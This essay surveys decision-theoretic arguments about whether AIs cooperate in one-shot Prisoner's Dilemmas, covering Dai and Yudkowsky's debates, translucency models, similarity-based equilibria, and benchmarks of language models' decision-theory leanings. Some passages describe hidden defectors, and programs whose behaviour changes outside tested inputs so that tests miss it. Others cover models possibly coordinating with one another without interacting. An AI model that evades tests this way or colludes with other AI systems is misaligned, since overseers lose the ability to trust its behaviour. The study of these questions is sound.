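A small group can still have a reason to cooperate if its decision affects whether everyone else does. If Type A species build 30% of AIs, Type D individuals build 10%, and both build timeless AIs, those AIs would earn 0.2 each. If Type D individuals built defectors instead, timeless AIs would make up only 30% of the population, less than the one third needed for them to cooperate, and everyone would get 0.

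Dai did not consider the problem solved. Nobody knows the actual proportions, so Dai suggested building an AI that would estimate them and then decide what to turn itself into. Intuitions come from unconscious reasoning, which may resemble the explicit reasoning of Type D individuals, so those individuals' decisions could be correlated with more of the universe than they seem to be. Dai also found it strange that building defectors could be the wrong decision when the people who do it would end up better off.

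### Whether the hidden defector has chosen well

One answer, which causal decision theorists also give about Newcomb's Problem, is that an agent can sometimes do better by being irrational. In an example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy has learned of an indiscretion by Donald and is considering blackmail. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion also becomes public, and both suffer. Stormy knows that paying is better for him, so she blackmails him. If she knew he was irrational enough to refuse, she would leave him alone. Donald would then be better off, but this does not make refusing rational.

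A logical decision theorist could likewise reply that the hidden defector does well without having chosen well, but this reply is awkward for Yudkowsky because he rejects the same defence when causal decision theorists use it. Dai similarly argued that if smart agents are the ones who win, the designer who carries out the memory-erasing plan must be the smart one.

Unlike Donald, who would benefit because Stormy knows how he would choose, the hidden defector benefits because nobody knows how it will choose. It would lose this advantage if proof of code were available.

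### The mixed-population puzzle

Dai had posed a compact version of the puzzle in 2009. Omega has built two timeless AIs that cannot modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. A human designer submits a third AI, and Omega shows its code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing.

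Suppose the designer submits a causal AI. Each timeless AI has an even chance of facing the other timeless AI, which will make the same decision. Under the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 0.5 and defecting 0, so the timeless AIs cooperate. The causal AI defects and gets 3 when it plays, while a timeless AI in its place would have gotten 2. Dai argued that even a timeless designer should submit the causal AI.

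In this game, the third AI exploits the timeless AIs even though they know exactly what code it runs. They would also need to know that the opponent they face is the one running that code.

Yudkowsky replied that he had designed timeless decision theory for problems where the payoff depends only on the decision an agent makes. In Dai's game, the payoff also depends on how the third AI's decision responds to the decisions of the other two. Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if the timeless AIs decided to defect whenever the designer submitted a causal AI. The designer would then get 0 from a causal AI and 2 from a timeless one, so she would submit a timeless one. But the designer could just as well decide to ignore this threat. Yudkowsky said that who acts first in such cases is an open problem.

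In 2023, Dai included a larger version of the puzzle in a list of seven problems in decision theory. In this version, most agents follow logical decision theory, a few follow causal decision theory, and nobody knows which are which. The causal agents do better when agents are paired at random. Dai had come to doubt that logical decision theory was a clear advance, and thought it might have interested more philosophers if its supporters had said it showed that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised.

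Some participants thought the causal agents were just benefiting from an ordinary strategic advantage. You benefit when others believe their choices are correlated with yours and you know they aren't, just as you benefit from being able to cheat when everyone thinks you can't. Dai answered that nobody in the puzzle is fooled, because everyone knows that the population includes causal agents and is as uncertain about each stranger as they should be.

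Another participant suggested that the advantage comes from belonging to a minority. If all the agents followed logical decision theory, but 99% were in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms, those in red rooms could perhaps defect against the rest in the same way. Dai replied that the puzzle is not symmetrical, since a few logical agents among many causal agents gain nothing, because the causal agents defect anyway. The participant agreed that evolution would favour causal behaviour when agents can't see each other's decision theories. But he thought logical agents could imitate that behaviour if they cared about evolutionary success, and could otherwise choose to earn more in the short run.

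Another objection was that the logical agents would stop cooperating if they could secretly rewrite their own code. Dai disagreed, because each agent would reason that if it rewrote itself to defect, the others would do the same. This is similar to Yudkowsky's argument against the designer's exception. Dai accepted that argument for agents that already follow logical decision theory, but the human designers in the original scenario may not follow that theory.

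Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, thought no decision theory could be best against every opponent. In Kosoy's model, agents start by demanding the best outcome they could hope for, then gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee what its members demand. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, three identical agents all end up cooperating. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, it may defect while the other two cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different rates, they may all defect. Kosoy concluded that a causal agent could switch to some version of this approach without doing any worse in the three-player game. Dai found this plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said it left open how an agent should choose its initial assumptions.

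## The view that partial knowledge can be enough

A defector does better than the conditional cooperators around it when nobody can tell it apart from them. If others could detect it even some of the time, its advantage would shrink and might reverse. Agents may therefore be able to cooperate while knowing only part of each other's decision procedures, and several models quantify how much knowledge this would require.

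### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a book that tries to derive morality from self-interest. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act that is best for it at the time, so it defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it recognises as another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (2009) summarises Gauthier as concluding that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than to maximise one's own utility.

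One condition is how well others can detect an agent's disposition. If agents were opaque, straightforward maximisers could pass for constrained ones and exploit them. Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty.

Recognising other agents' dispositions better than chance is not always enough. Suppose constrained maximisers make up a share *f* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *e*. Under the payoffs used here, constrained maximisers earn 2*fm* − (1 − *f*)*e* on average and straightforward maximisers earn 3*fe*.

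| Share of constrained maximisers | Chance two of them recognise each other | Chance a straightforward maximiser fools one | Constrained maximisers earn | Straightforward maximisers earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Constrained maximisers do better when *m*/*e*, the ratio of how often they recognise each other to how often they fall for an impostor, is greater than 1 + 1/(2*f*), where *f* is their share of the population. The ratio must be above two if they are half the population and above six if they are a tenth of it. Even if they are almost the whole population, it must be above 1.5.

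According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), critics were most sceptical of another part of Gauthier's argument, the idea that agents who care only about results would adopt a disposition that constrains their later choices. Gauthier also did not specify how they would do it. Parfit (2001) challenged the assumption that if a disposition is in our interests, it is rational to act on it. If we are too translucent to bluff, it could be in our interests to be genuinely disposed to carry out our threats. Gauthier would then seem committed to calling it rational to carry out a threat that harms everyone.

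This matters less for two AIs, because a designer can build in a disposition whether or not acting on it counts as rational. But the other AI still has to detect the disposition.

### Signals that are costly to fake

In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Ken Binmore, who had also argued against superrationality, rejects the idea that people can reliably signal how they will act, through involuntary facial expressions or in any other way. He writes that game theorists call this idea the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy," that Darwin considered it at length and rejected it, and that any newspaper contains plenty of stories of successful deceit.

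Binmore has another explanation for why slightly more than half of strangers cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in the laboratory. He thinks the game triggers a social norm from everyday life, where people meet again and can punish those who cheat. When subjects play many rounds, each against a new opponent, they learn that the norm does not fit. He cites two surveys of experiments on contributing to a public good, a game with a similar structure, in which about 90% of subjects ended up contributing nothing. If Binmore is right, the early cooperation is not evidence that people can read each other.

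The economist Robert Frank, whom Binmore criticises together with Gauthier, had offered a reason why people might be able to see each other's dispositions. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, begins with blushing, which may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar. But being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt can stop people from cheating even when cheating would be in their interest, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it. Another review, *passions within reason* (2015), adds that such commitments are difficult and burdensome to fake.

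For a cost to keep a signal honest, it has to fall mainly on fakers. The anthropologist Cronk points out in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* that not all honest signals are costly, and that not every cost to the signaller keeps the signal honest. For example, a blush may do an honest person no harm and still be hard for a liar to suppress.

Suppose nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator who loses nothing by giving an honest signal and cooperates with anyone who gives it. An honest signaller gets 2, while a defector who fakes the signal gets 3 minus whatever it loses by faking. Faking is therefore worse than honest cooperation if that loss is more than 1. If the loss is between 1 and 3, a defector who cannot become a cooperator will still fake, because others would recognise an open defector and leave it with 0.

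These figures are costs per encounter. If a designer can pay once to make a defector look trustworthy and then use it in 10,000 encounters, a one-time cost of 1,000 comes to 0.1 per encounter. Frank's argument also depends on biology, since people do not choose whether to blush. An AI would have a signal like this only if its designer built it in, and a designer could build the same signal into a defector.

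### Decisions that leak

In another model, players can detect each other's decisions rather than the dispositions behind them. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued brings a larger penalty *p*. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but the decision leaks with probability *ε*. Each firm believes that if its plan to sue leaks, the other will sue too. It therefore expects suing to bring *r* and cost *pε*, so it does not sue if *pε* is greater than *r*.

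The payoffs used here have the same structure, with *r* = 1 and *p* = 3. If an agent expects the other to cooperate unless it learns of a betrayal, it expects cooperation for certain if it cooperates and with probability 1 − *ε* if it defects, where *ε* is the chance that its defection leaks. The gap between these probabilities is *ε*, so the agent should cooperate if *ε* is more than a third, the same threshold as before.

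A leak is a physical influence, so even a causal decision theorist can accept this argument. It doesn't help two AIs that choose simultaneously with no channel between them, but the formal model does not require a leak. Standard game theory holds a player's beliefs about the others fixed while she compares her own strategies. Halpern and Pass let those beliefs change with the strategy she is considering, for any reason, possibly including logical correlation.

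Their main theorem assumes that each player is rational, believes the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies, believes the others believe this too, and so on. Such players may use any strategy that survives the repeated removal of "minimax dominated" strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best result from cooperating is 2 and the worst from defecting is 0, so cooperation survives. Defection also survives, so translucent players who meet the theorem's conditions may do either. If each player instead believes that switching would leave the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, only defection survives.

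*Translucent Players* (2016) uses the same approach to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas. A player might believe there is some chance that the other player would detect a switch to defection and defect too. This explanation competes with Binmore's because it attributes cooperation in the laboratory to subjects' beliefs about being detected, even if those beliefs are mistaken.

### Programs that act on a belief

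In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, two players each submit a computer program from a finite library that both know. Each program then receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program in the library. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines which belief a program receives, given the program its opponent submitted.

For each possible opponent, a program checks whether it would cooperate if it were certain to face that opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level.

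Suppose a program assigns probability 0.6 to facing a conditional cooperator, with which it would cooperate, and 0.4 to facing a defector, with which it would not. It cooperates if its caution level is 0.5 and defects if it is 0.7. If the probabilities are accurate and the conditional cooperator does whatever the program does, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so the more cautious program misses out on 0.8. Under these payoffs, a caution level of just over a third would be enough to ensure that the program cooperates only when it expects to gain.

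This calculation assumes that the conditional cooperator has identified the program correctly, but the rule does not ensure this. The program checks how each candidate would act if it knew exactly whom it was facing, while the real opponent has only a belief about this. If the opponent also computes a total of 0.6 but has a caution level of 0.7, it defects, and the first program gets −1 even though it was right to consider the opponent a conditional cooperator.

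### When partial transparency changes nothing

Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable deviations applies to a player who can make any program she might submit take any action she wants, in response to any belief it might receive, without being detected. If both players can do this, the equilibria in which neither randomises over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game.

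To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium but the first player's action is not a best response to the second player's action. She can replace her program with one that looks the same and plays a best response. The second player's program receives the same belief, so it takes the same action, and the first player gains. This contradicts the assumption that the original programs were in equilibrium. Each action must therefore be a best response to the other, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game remains available, because each player can submit a program that always plays her part in it.

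In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player cooperates in such equilibria if even one of them can deviate undetectably. By the same argument, the player who can do so must be defecting. The other player would get −1 by cooperating and at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects, so he defects too.

Test results, for example, permit such deviations. If a player sees only how a program behaved on certain test inputs, the program's owner can change its behaviour on every other input without the player noticing. This is another reason the single-player puzzles in Dai's contest are poor evidence, unless an AI could not tell the final game from another puzzle.

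### Experiments with rising transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also tested how much transparency is needed for cooperation, using the same payoffs as here and a library of eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. Four simulate their opponent against simple programs and choose based on the result. For example, TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent would do against the program that always cooperates. The other two are DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

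The researchers generated beliefs in two ways. In both, a program gives the most weight to the candidates most similar to its actual opponent. The behavioural version counts two programs as similar if they act alike against most of the library, and the syntactic version does so if a few edits would turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other.

They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, starting from eight equally likely programs. At a transparency of 0, the belief removes no uncertainty, and at 1 it identifies the opponent's program exactly. At 0.48, the average remaining uncertainty is about the same as with three equally likely programs.

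The researchers raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at several levels of caution and found every equilibrium at each step. They also simulated populations that started as random mixtures of the eight programs, in which programs that scored above average became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution level | Behavioural similarity | Syntactic similarity |
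|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. The change was abrupt. With behavioural similarity and a caution level of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but every population reached full cooperation at 0.48.

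Below the thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in three cases in the behavioural version: at a transparency of 0.03 with caution 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 with caution 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 with caution 0.9. In those cases, some equilibria had partial cooperation, but no population settled on one. The populations kept cycling among DupocBot, CupodBot, TitForTatBot and EBot (another program that simulates its opponent), and both players cooperated in about a fifth of encounters.

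The clean thresholds depend partly on an unsolved problem about proof lengths, which affects how DupocBot plays against two other programs. The results above assume one answer. Under the other, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at high levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency and then disappear.

These experiments support the claim that partial knowledge can be enough, and at a caution level of 0.5 surprisingly little is needed. But the programs were given their beliefs, along with a complete list of the programs they might face. An AI that meets a stranger from another planet has no such list and would have to decide for itself how likely each kind of opponent is.

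### A single number for similarity

Agents might need even less information. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study agents that see only one number, measuring how differently the two of them make the decision at hand. Their main example adds 1 to each of this dilemma's payoffs. Each AI's designer chooses a threshold, and the AI cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each AI.

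If Alice and Bob both choose a threshold of 1, their AIs always cooperate and get 2 each. Suppose Alice lowers hers to 0.75 so that her AI defects more often. Both AIs now see a number between 0.25 and 1.25. Alice's AI cooperates 50% of the time, but Bob's cooperates only 75% of the time. Alice's expected payoff falls to 1.75, so she has no reason to make the change.

Dai argued for the exception on the grounds that nothing Alice writes in her AI can change what Bob's AI does. That is no longer true here, because making her AI defect more also makes it less similar to Bob's. Alice can see this without accepting logical decision theory, since her choice of threshold causally affects the number that Bob's AI sees.

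But the designers have to coordinate on the same threshold. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium if both choose it. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is also an equilibrium, but then both AIs always defect. If Alice chooses 1 and Bob chooses 0.5, her AI cooperates half the time and his never does, so she gets −0.5 and he gets 1.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff they could secure against a hostile opponent. Full access to each other's code supports the same set of outcomes. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. For example, one player may always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. But if the measure treats both players alike, rates no program as closer to a given program than that program's own copy, and meets one further technical condition,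 the best equilibria in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma give both players the same payoff. This would settle the dispute that two timeless agents might have over how to share the gains.

Learning to cooperate this way was harder in practice than in theory. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns improving their play against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar opponents improves a network's payoff only if the opponent already does the same, so neither network could gain by starting.

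The researchers then added an initial stage in which they trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. In the end, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium in which players reason directly from their similarity. Each player assumes that if she switches to another strategy, the other player will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stay put. If *b* is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if *b* is 1, the players reason as exact copies. Under the payoffs used here, a player expects 3(1 − *b*) from abandoning mutual cooperation, so cooperation is stable if *b*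 is at least one third. Mutual defection is stable only if *b* is at most one third. Unlike Alice's reasoning about thresholds, this requires each player to treat her own choice as evidence about the other's.

### Signals with no link to behaviour

In all these models, a signal supports cooperation only if it would change when the agent's behaviour changed. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in their own model, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game if the number the AIs see is always the same.

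Language models do not always follow this condition. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, using scores from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions from each model at each score. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its decisions, and never at 100%.

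The researchers then based the scores on the models' answers to different tests, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, science and personality. The choice of test made little or no difference to how often the models cooperated, although agreement about science questions seems a poor guide to whether one model will betray another. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to random scores. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models cooperated in some cases after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as highly similar to their own.

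A hidden defector could exploit agents like these without faking anything. Its score would be just as high whatever it did, so it would get 3 against every agent that trusted the score.

The same problem affects an AI that reasons only from the fact that the stranger is highly intelligent. Alice's AI is equally intelligent with or without an exception for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so another AI can't tell from its intelligence whether it has one. The only equilibrium between the designers is therefore mutual defection. This conclusion assumes that the two designers decide independently, which Yudkowsky denied.

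## Would intelligent agents converge on the same decision procedure?

Yudkowsky expected good reasoners to end up deciding in much the same way, so he denied that the two designers decide independently. He told Dai that agents with a wide variety of starting points were likely to converge on timeless decision theory. If so, an AI that knew only that a stranger was highly intelligent could infer roughly how the stranger decides. Convergence can help even if it isn't universal, because once conditional cooperators are known to make up more than a third of the population, they can gain by cooperating with strangers.

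### Agents that rewrite themselves

The main argument for convergence starts from an agent's ability to change its own code. Suppose an agent that follows causal decision theory expects to face Newcomb's Problem tomorrow, and the predictor will read its code tonight. If the agent leaves its code alone, the predictor will foresee that it will take both boxes, and the agent will get $1,000. If the agent rewrites itself now to take only one box, it will get $1,000,000. The rewrite causes the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory recommends it.

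An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not change its decision procedure when it had the chance. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky treats this as a highly desirable property for an AI that can modify itself. A causal agent that expects to meet predictors is not reflectively consistent. He claims that a timeless agent is, at least in problems where the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on the algorithm behind the decision.

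A causal agent that rewrites itself need not become a timeless one. In Yudkowsky's example, a causal agent rewrites itself at 7am. If a predictor will read its code at 8am, the rewrite can affect the prediction, so the new code takes one box. But if another predictor read its code at 6:59am, the rewrite can't change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever that box holds, so the new code takes both against this predictor. A good predictor would have foreseen the rewrite, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

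The same holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a conditional cooperator will read the agent's code at 8am, the agent can get 2 instead of 0 by rewriting itself at 7am to cooperate with the cooperator. If the cooperator read the code at 6:59am, the agent has no such reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky added that estimates of how common different kinds of agents are also count as "before 7am," because they rest on facts settled before the rewrite. Two strangers who can't see each other's code have little besides such estimates to go on, so the rewrite gives a causal agent no reason to cooperate with a stranger.

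Yudkowsky called the result "a crippled and inelegant form" of timeless decision theory. Another participant in the forum discussions said it could cooperate with agents that its rewritten code had causally affected, but not with complete strangers. Dai thought the causal agent would switch to exceptionless decision theory, with its earlier self as the creator, and would then not want to change again. Self-modification therefore seems to have more than one possible end point, depending on where the agent starts.

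The causal agent's successor is vulnerable to extortion, which might count against it. Dai imagined an alien AI that modifies itself to start a war, even a mutually destructive one, with any successor of a causal agent that refuses to hand over 99% of its resources. If the alien can prove it made this commitment before the causal agent rewrote itself, the successor treats the threat as settled and hands over the resources. Dai thought an updateless agent might be a less attractive target, because it would consider how its willingness to give in affects whether anyone threatens it. But a causal agent wouldn't rewrite itself differently for this reason, because it reasons that the threat already exists.

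### Why a defector might stay a defector

Dai turned the limits of the 7am example into an argument against convergence:

1. An agent starts out defecting in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and has no way to give others trustworthy evidence that it has rewritten itself.
2. Other agents must therefore treat it the same whether or not it has.
3. Suppose it expects to meet a timeless agent later. Whether that agent cooperates does not depend on what the first agent does now.
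4. If the first agent becomes a conditional cooperator, it may cooperate where it would have defected. It would then get 2 instead of 3, or −1 instead of 0.
5. It therefore keeps defecting. If it also expects to face Newcomb's Problem, it will rewrite itself to handle that, but the new code will still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Yudkowsky rejected the third step for cases where the other agent can guess the first agent's code. He argued that the other agent is then simulating the first, or something very like it, and will cooperate only if it predicts that the first is a conditional cooperator. Dai replied that this was already timeless reasoning, because a causal agent that has not yet rewritten itself does not think its decision can change a stranger's guess.

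Yudkowsky conceded that pure causal agents would not turn into pure timeless agents and would cooperate only with those who saw their code after the rewrite. But he doubted that real agents start out as pure causal agents. He pointed out that people feel at least some pull towards taking one box if the stakes are high enough, and that most would find it silly to treat a predictor differently because it looked a minute before 7am. He also asked whether causal decision theory was likely to appear anywhere except as a theory that human philosophers defend in words.

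His evidence was weak. In some informal tests he ran in an online chat, most respondents chose in a pattern that fitted timeless decision theory better than its rivals, and those who would take one box also seemed to share other timeless intuitions. But taking one box against a predictor is very different from cooperating with a stranger, and most of the people who answered Hofstadter's letter defected. Even if humans do start out with partly timeless intuitions, that would be little evidence about minds that evolved elsewhere or that someone built by accident.

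Dai's argument is also limited by its assumption that nobody can learn or guess the agent's code. Dai suspected that a causal agent would stop short of timeless decision theory as long as it saw any chance of meeting someone who couldn't learn or guess its code, but would come closer to it as that chance shrank towards zero. So the two sides disagree more about how well strangers can guess than about what self-modification does. If strangers guess well, agents have more reason to converge, but agents that converge for this reason already know a good deal about each other.

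Dai doubted that timeless agents would stay timeless either. In one version of the mixed-population puzzle, an agent plays for itself against two timeless AIs that have read its code. Dai argued that a timeless agent would rewrite itself as a causal one before the game. Yudkowsky said this should never happen, because anything that made the agent want to become causal should make it defect instead. Dai answered that rewriting itself, unlike defecting alone, makes the agent look exactly like one that had been causal from the start, so the other AIs cannot punish it for having changed.

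Yudkowsky compared such a player to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. Other players have to take the cardboard's move as given, but they may still cooperate if they are unlikely to be facing it. However, someone who writes "D" on the cardboard because she expects the other players to cooperate is reasoning about their response, and they can take that into account.

### Same procedure, different choices

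Even if all advanced agents converged on the same decision procedure, they might not make the same choices. One participant in the 2009 discussion held that if two AIs use the same decision theory, and both know this, they can only both cooperate or both defect. Nesov disagreed because a decision procedure takes an agent's knowledge as input, so two agents with the same procedure can choose differently if they know different things, even when the problem looks symmetrical.

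For example, two timeless AIs might both follow the rule of cooperating when more than a third of strangers are conditional cooperators. The first estimates from its evidence that the share is 40%, so it expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and it cooperates. The second has seen different evidence and estimates 30%, so it expects −0.1 from cooperating, and it defects. The first AI gets −1 even though its opponent follows the same rule. It could avoid this if it knew the second AI's estimate, but it can't learn what evidence a stranger has seen just by being intelligent.

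Nesov concluded more broadly that giving up causal decision theory only makes cooperation possible. Whether agents cooperate depends on what each knows about the other and how it knows it.

A shared procedure also has to determine which form of cooperation the agents choose. This problem arises even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one agent might hold out for a lopsided arrangement, and it is worse when the players' positions differ. One participant asked Yudkowsky what two identical timeless agents would do in an arbitrary asymmetrical game if one counted its payoffs in human lives and the other in paperclips. Suppose they can choose among three deals, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

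| Deal | Lives saved | Paperclips made | Product of the two gains | Smaller share of what each could get at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 million | 4 | 40 million | 40% |
| Second | 6 million | 6 | 36 million | 60% |
| Third | 1 million | 10 | 10 million | 10% |

No deal is better than another for both sides. An agent that maximises the product of the gains picks the first deal, while one that wants the worse-off side to get as large a share as possible of its best result picks the second. Both rules treat the two sides alike, and neither requires deciding how many paperclips a life is worth. Two agents could therefore agree about Newcomb's Problem and the twins, and both want a fair deal, but still get nothing because they pick different deals.

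The game of Chicken raises a similar difficulty. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. If both follow the same procedure, both want to commit first. Yudkowsky took this as a strong sign that neither would succeed, but he could not say what they would do instead. An agent that relies on convergence would need others to share both its decision theory and its way of resolving such conflicts.

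### What current AI systems favour

Language models offer some evidence about how reasoning ability relates to decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors created a dataset, now called DTBench, of multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The first has 407 questions that test whether a model reasons correctly about such problems, for example by working out what a particular theory recommends. The second has 130 questions that ask about the model's own attitudes and, as Epoch AI notes, have no objectively correct answers.

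The attitude questions compare causal decision theory with evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about the world. An evidential agent takes one box because having done so is good evidence that the box is full, and it also cooperates with its twin. In most of these problems it acts as a functional agent would, but for a different reason.

More capable models tend to give fewer causal answers. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and co-authors with finding this trend, and Anthropic reported it again in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, quotes Anthropic's reason for measuring it, which is that models leaning towards evidential decision theory might cooperate better with one another without interacting directly. This could help them reach beneficial agreements but could also increase some risks.

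The dataset's creators later compared models by company. The correlation between skill at the first set of questions and rejection of causal answers was 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and 0.8 across all models. They also tested whether all models share a bias that the more capable ones just apply more accurately. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model's general skill still predicted its attitude to a problem after they controlled for how well it understood that problem. They said the cause was unclear.

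Mowshowitz suspected that the trend was towards something other than evidential decision theory, since Opus 4.7 denies endorsing that theory when asked directly. Members of the dataset's team replied, in the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that evidential and functional decision theory almost always agree on these questions, so the trend fits either. Leaving aside questions that also tested something else, they found 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Functional decision theory gives the same answer as evidential decision theory on 13 of these, so Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with either theory on those 13.

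Some of the questions set aside are poor measures of attitude. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal decision theorist. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. In the dataset, "no" is the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily give it.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked to name the correct theory. But the wording of a question can change a model's answer. In another test, one of the Fable models took both boxes by default, but took one box after the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

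Models that reject causal decision theory do not necessarily cooperate with strangers. When Kundu and colleagues gave nine models an ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without mentioning similarity, eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random. Functional decision theory also recommends defecting against a stranger whose choice seems unrelated to one's own, so the defections are compatible with it. But we can infer little from a model's view of Newcomb's Problem about how it will treat an unknown opponent.

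The models also reasoned differently from one another when given the other player's similarity score. Some treated the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity. Others took the score as the probability that both players would make the same choice, and had to guess what the other player would do the rest of the time. They usually assumed it would defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. Under the payoffs used here, a model making the first assumption should cooperate at any score above one third, while a model making the second should cooperate only above two thirds. If the two played each other at a score of 50%, the first would cooperate and the second would defect.

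### What agreement among models can show

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal check in which the major models all took one box in Newcomb's Problem and chose to smoke in the smoking example. Because the models are not independent, their agreement is weaker evidence for convergence than agreement among independent minds would be. The essay's first explanation is that they learned from human writing, in which these answers may be more common, particularly among people who discuss decision theory online. Another is that the answers are easier to reach by reasoning in words.

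Shared text alone is a weaker explanation for the link with capability, because weaker models learned from much of the same text. But newer models also differ from older ones in other ways. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitudes just as accurately as capability does. Some forum participants suggested that Anthropic trains more on LessWrong, or on text influenced by it, and that other companies then train on the output of Anthropic's models. Nobody has tested how a highly capable model would answer if it had never read any decision theory. Such a test would provide much better evidence about alien AIs.

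The Kimi experiment is direct evidence that training can push a capable model the other way. It used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, many Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the other player −1. For each problem, the researchers sampled 16 responses, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

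This method favours defection even though every copy would do better if they all cooperated. If eight responses cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection. The hidden defectors in Dai's mixed population have the same advantage.

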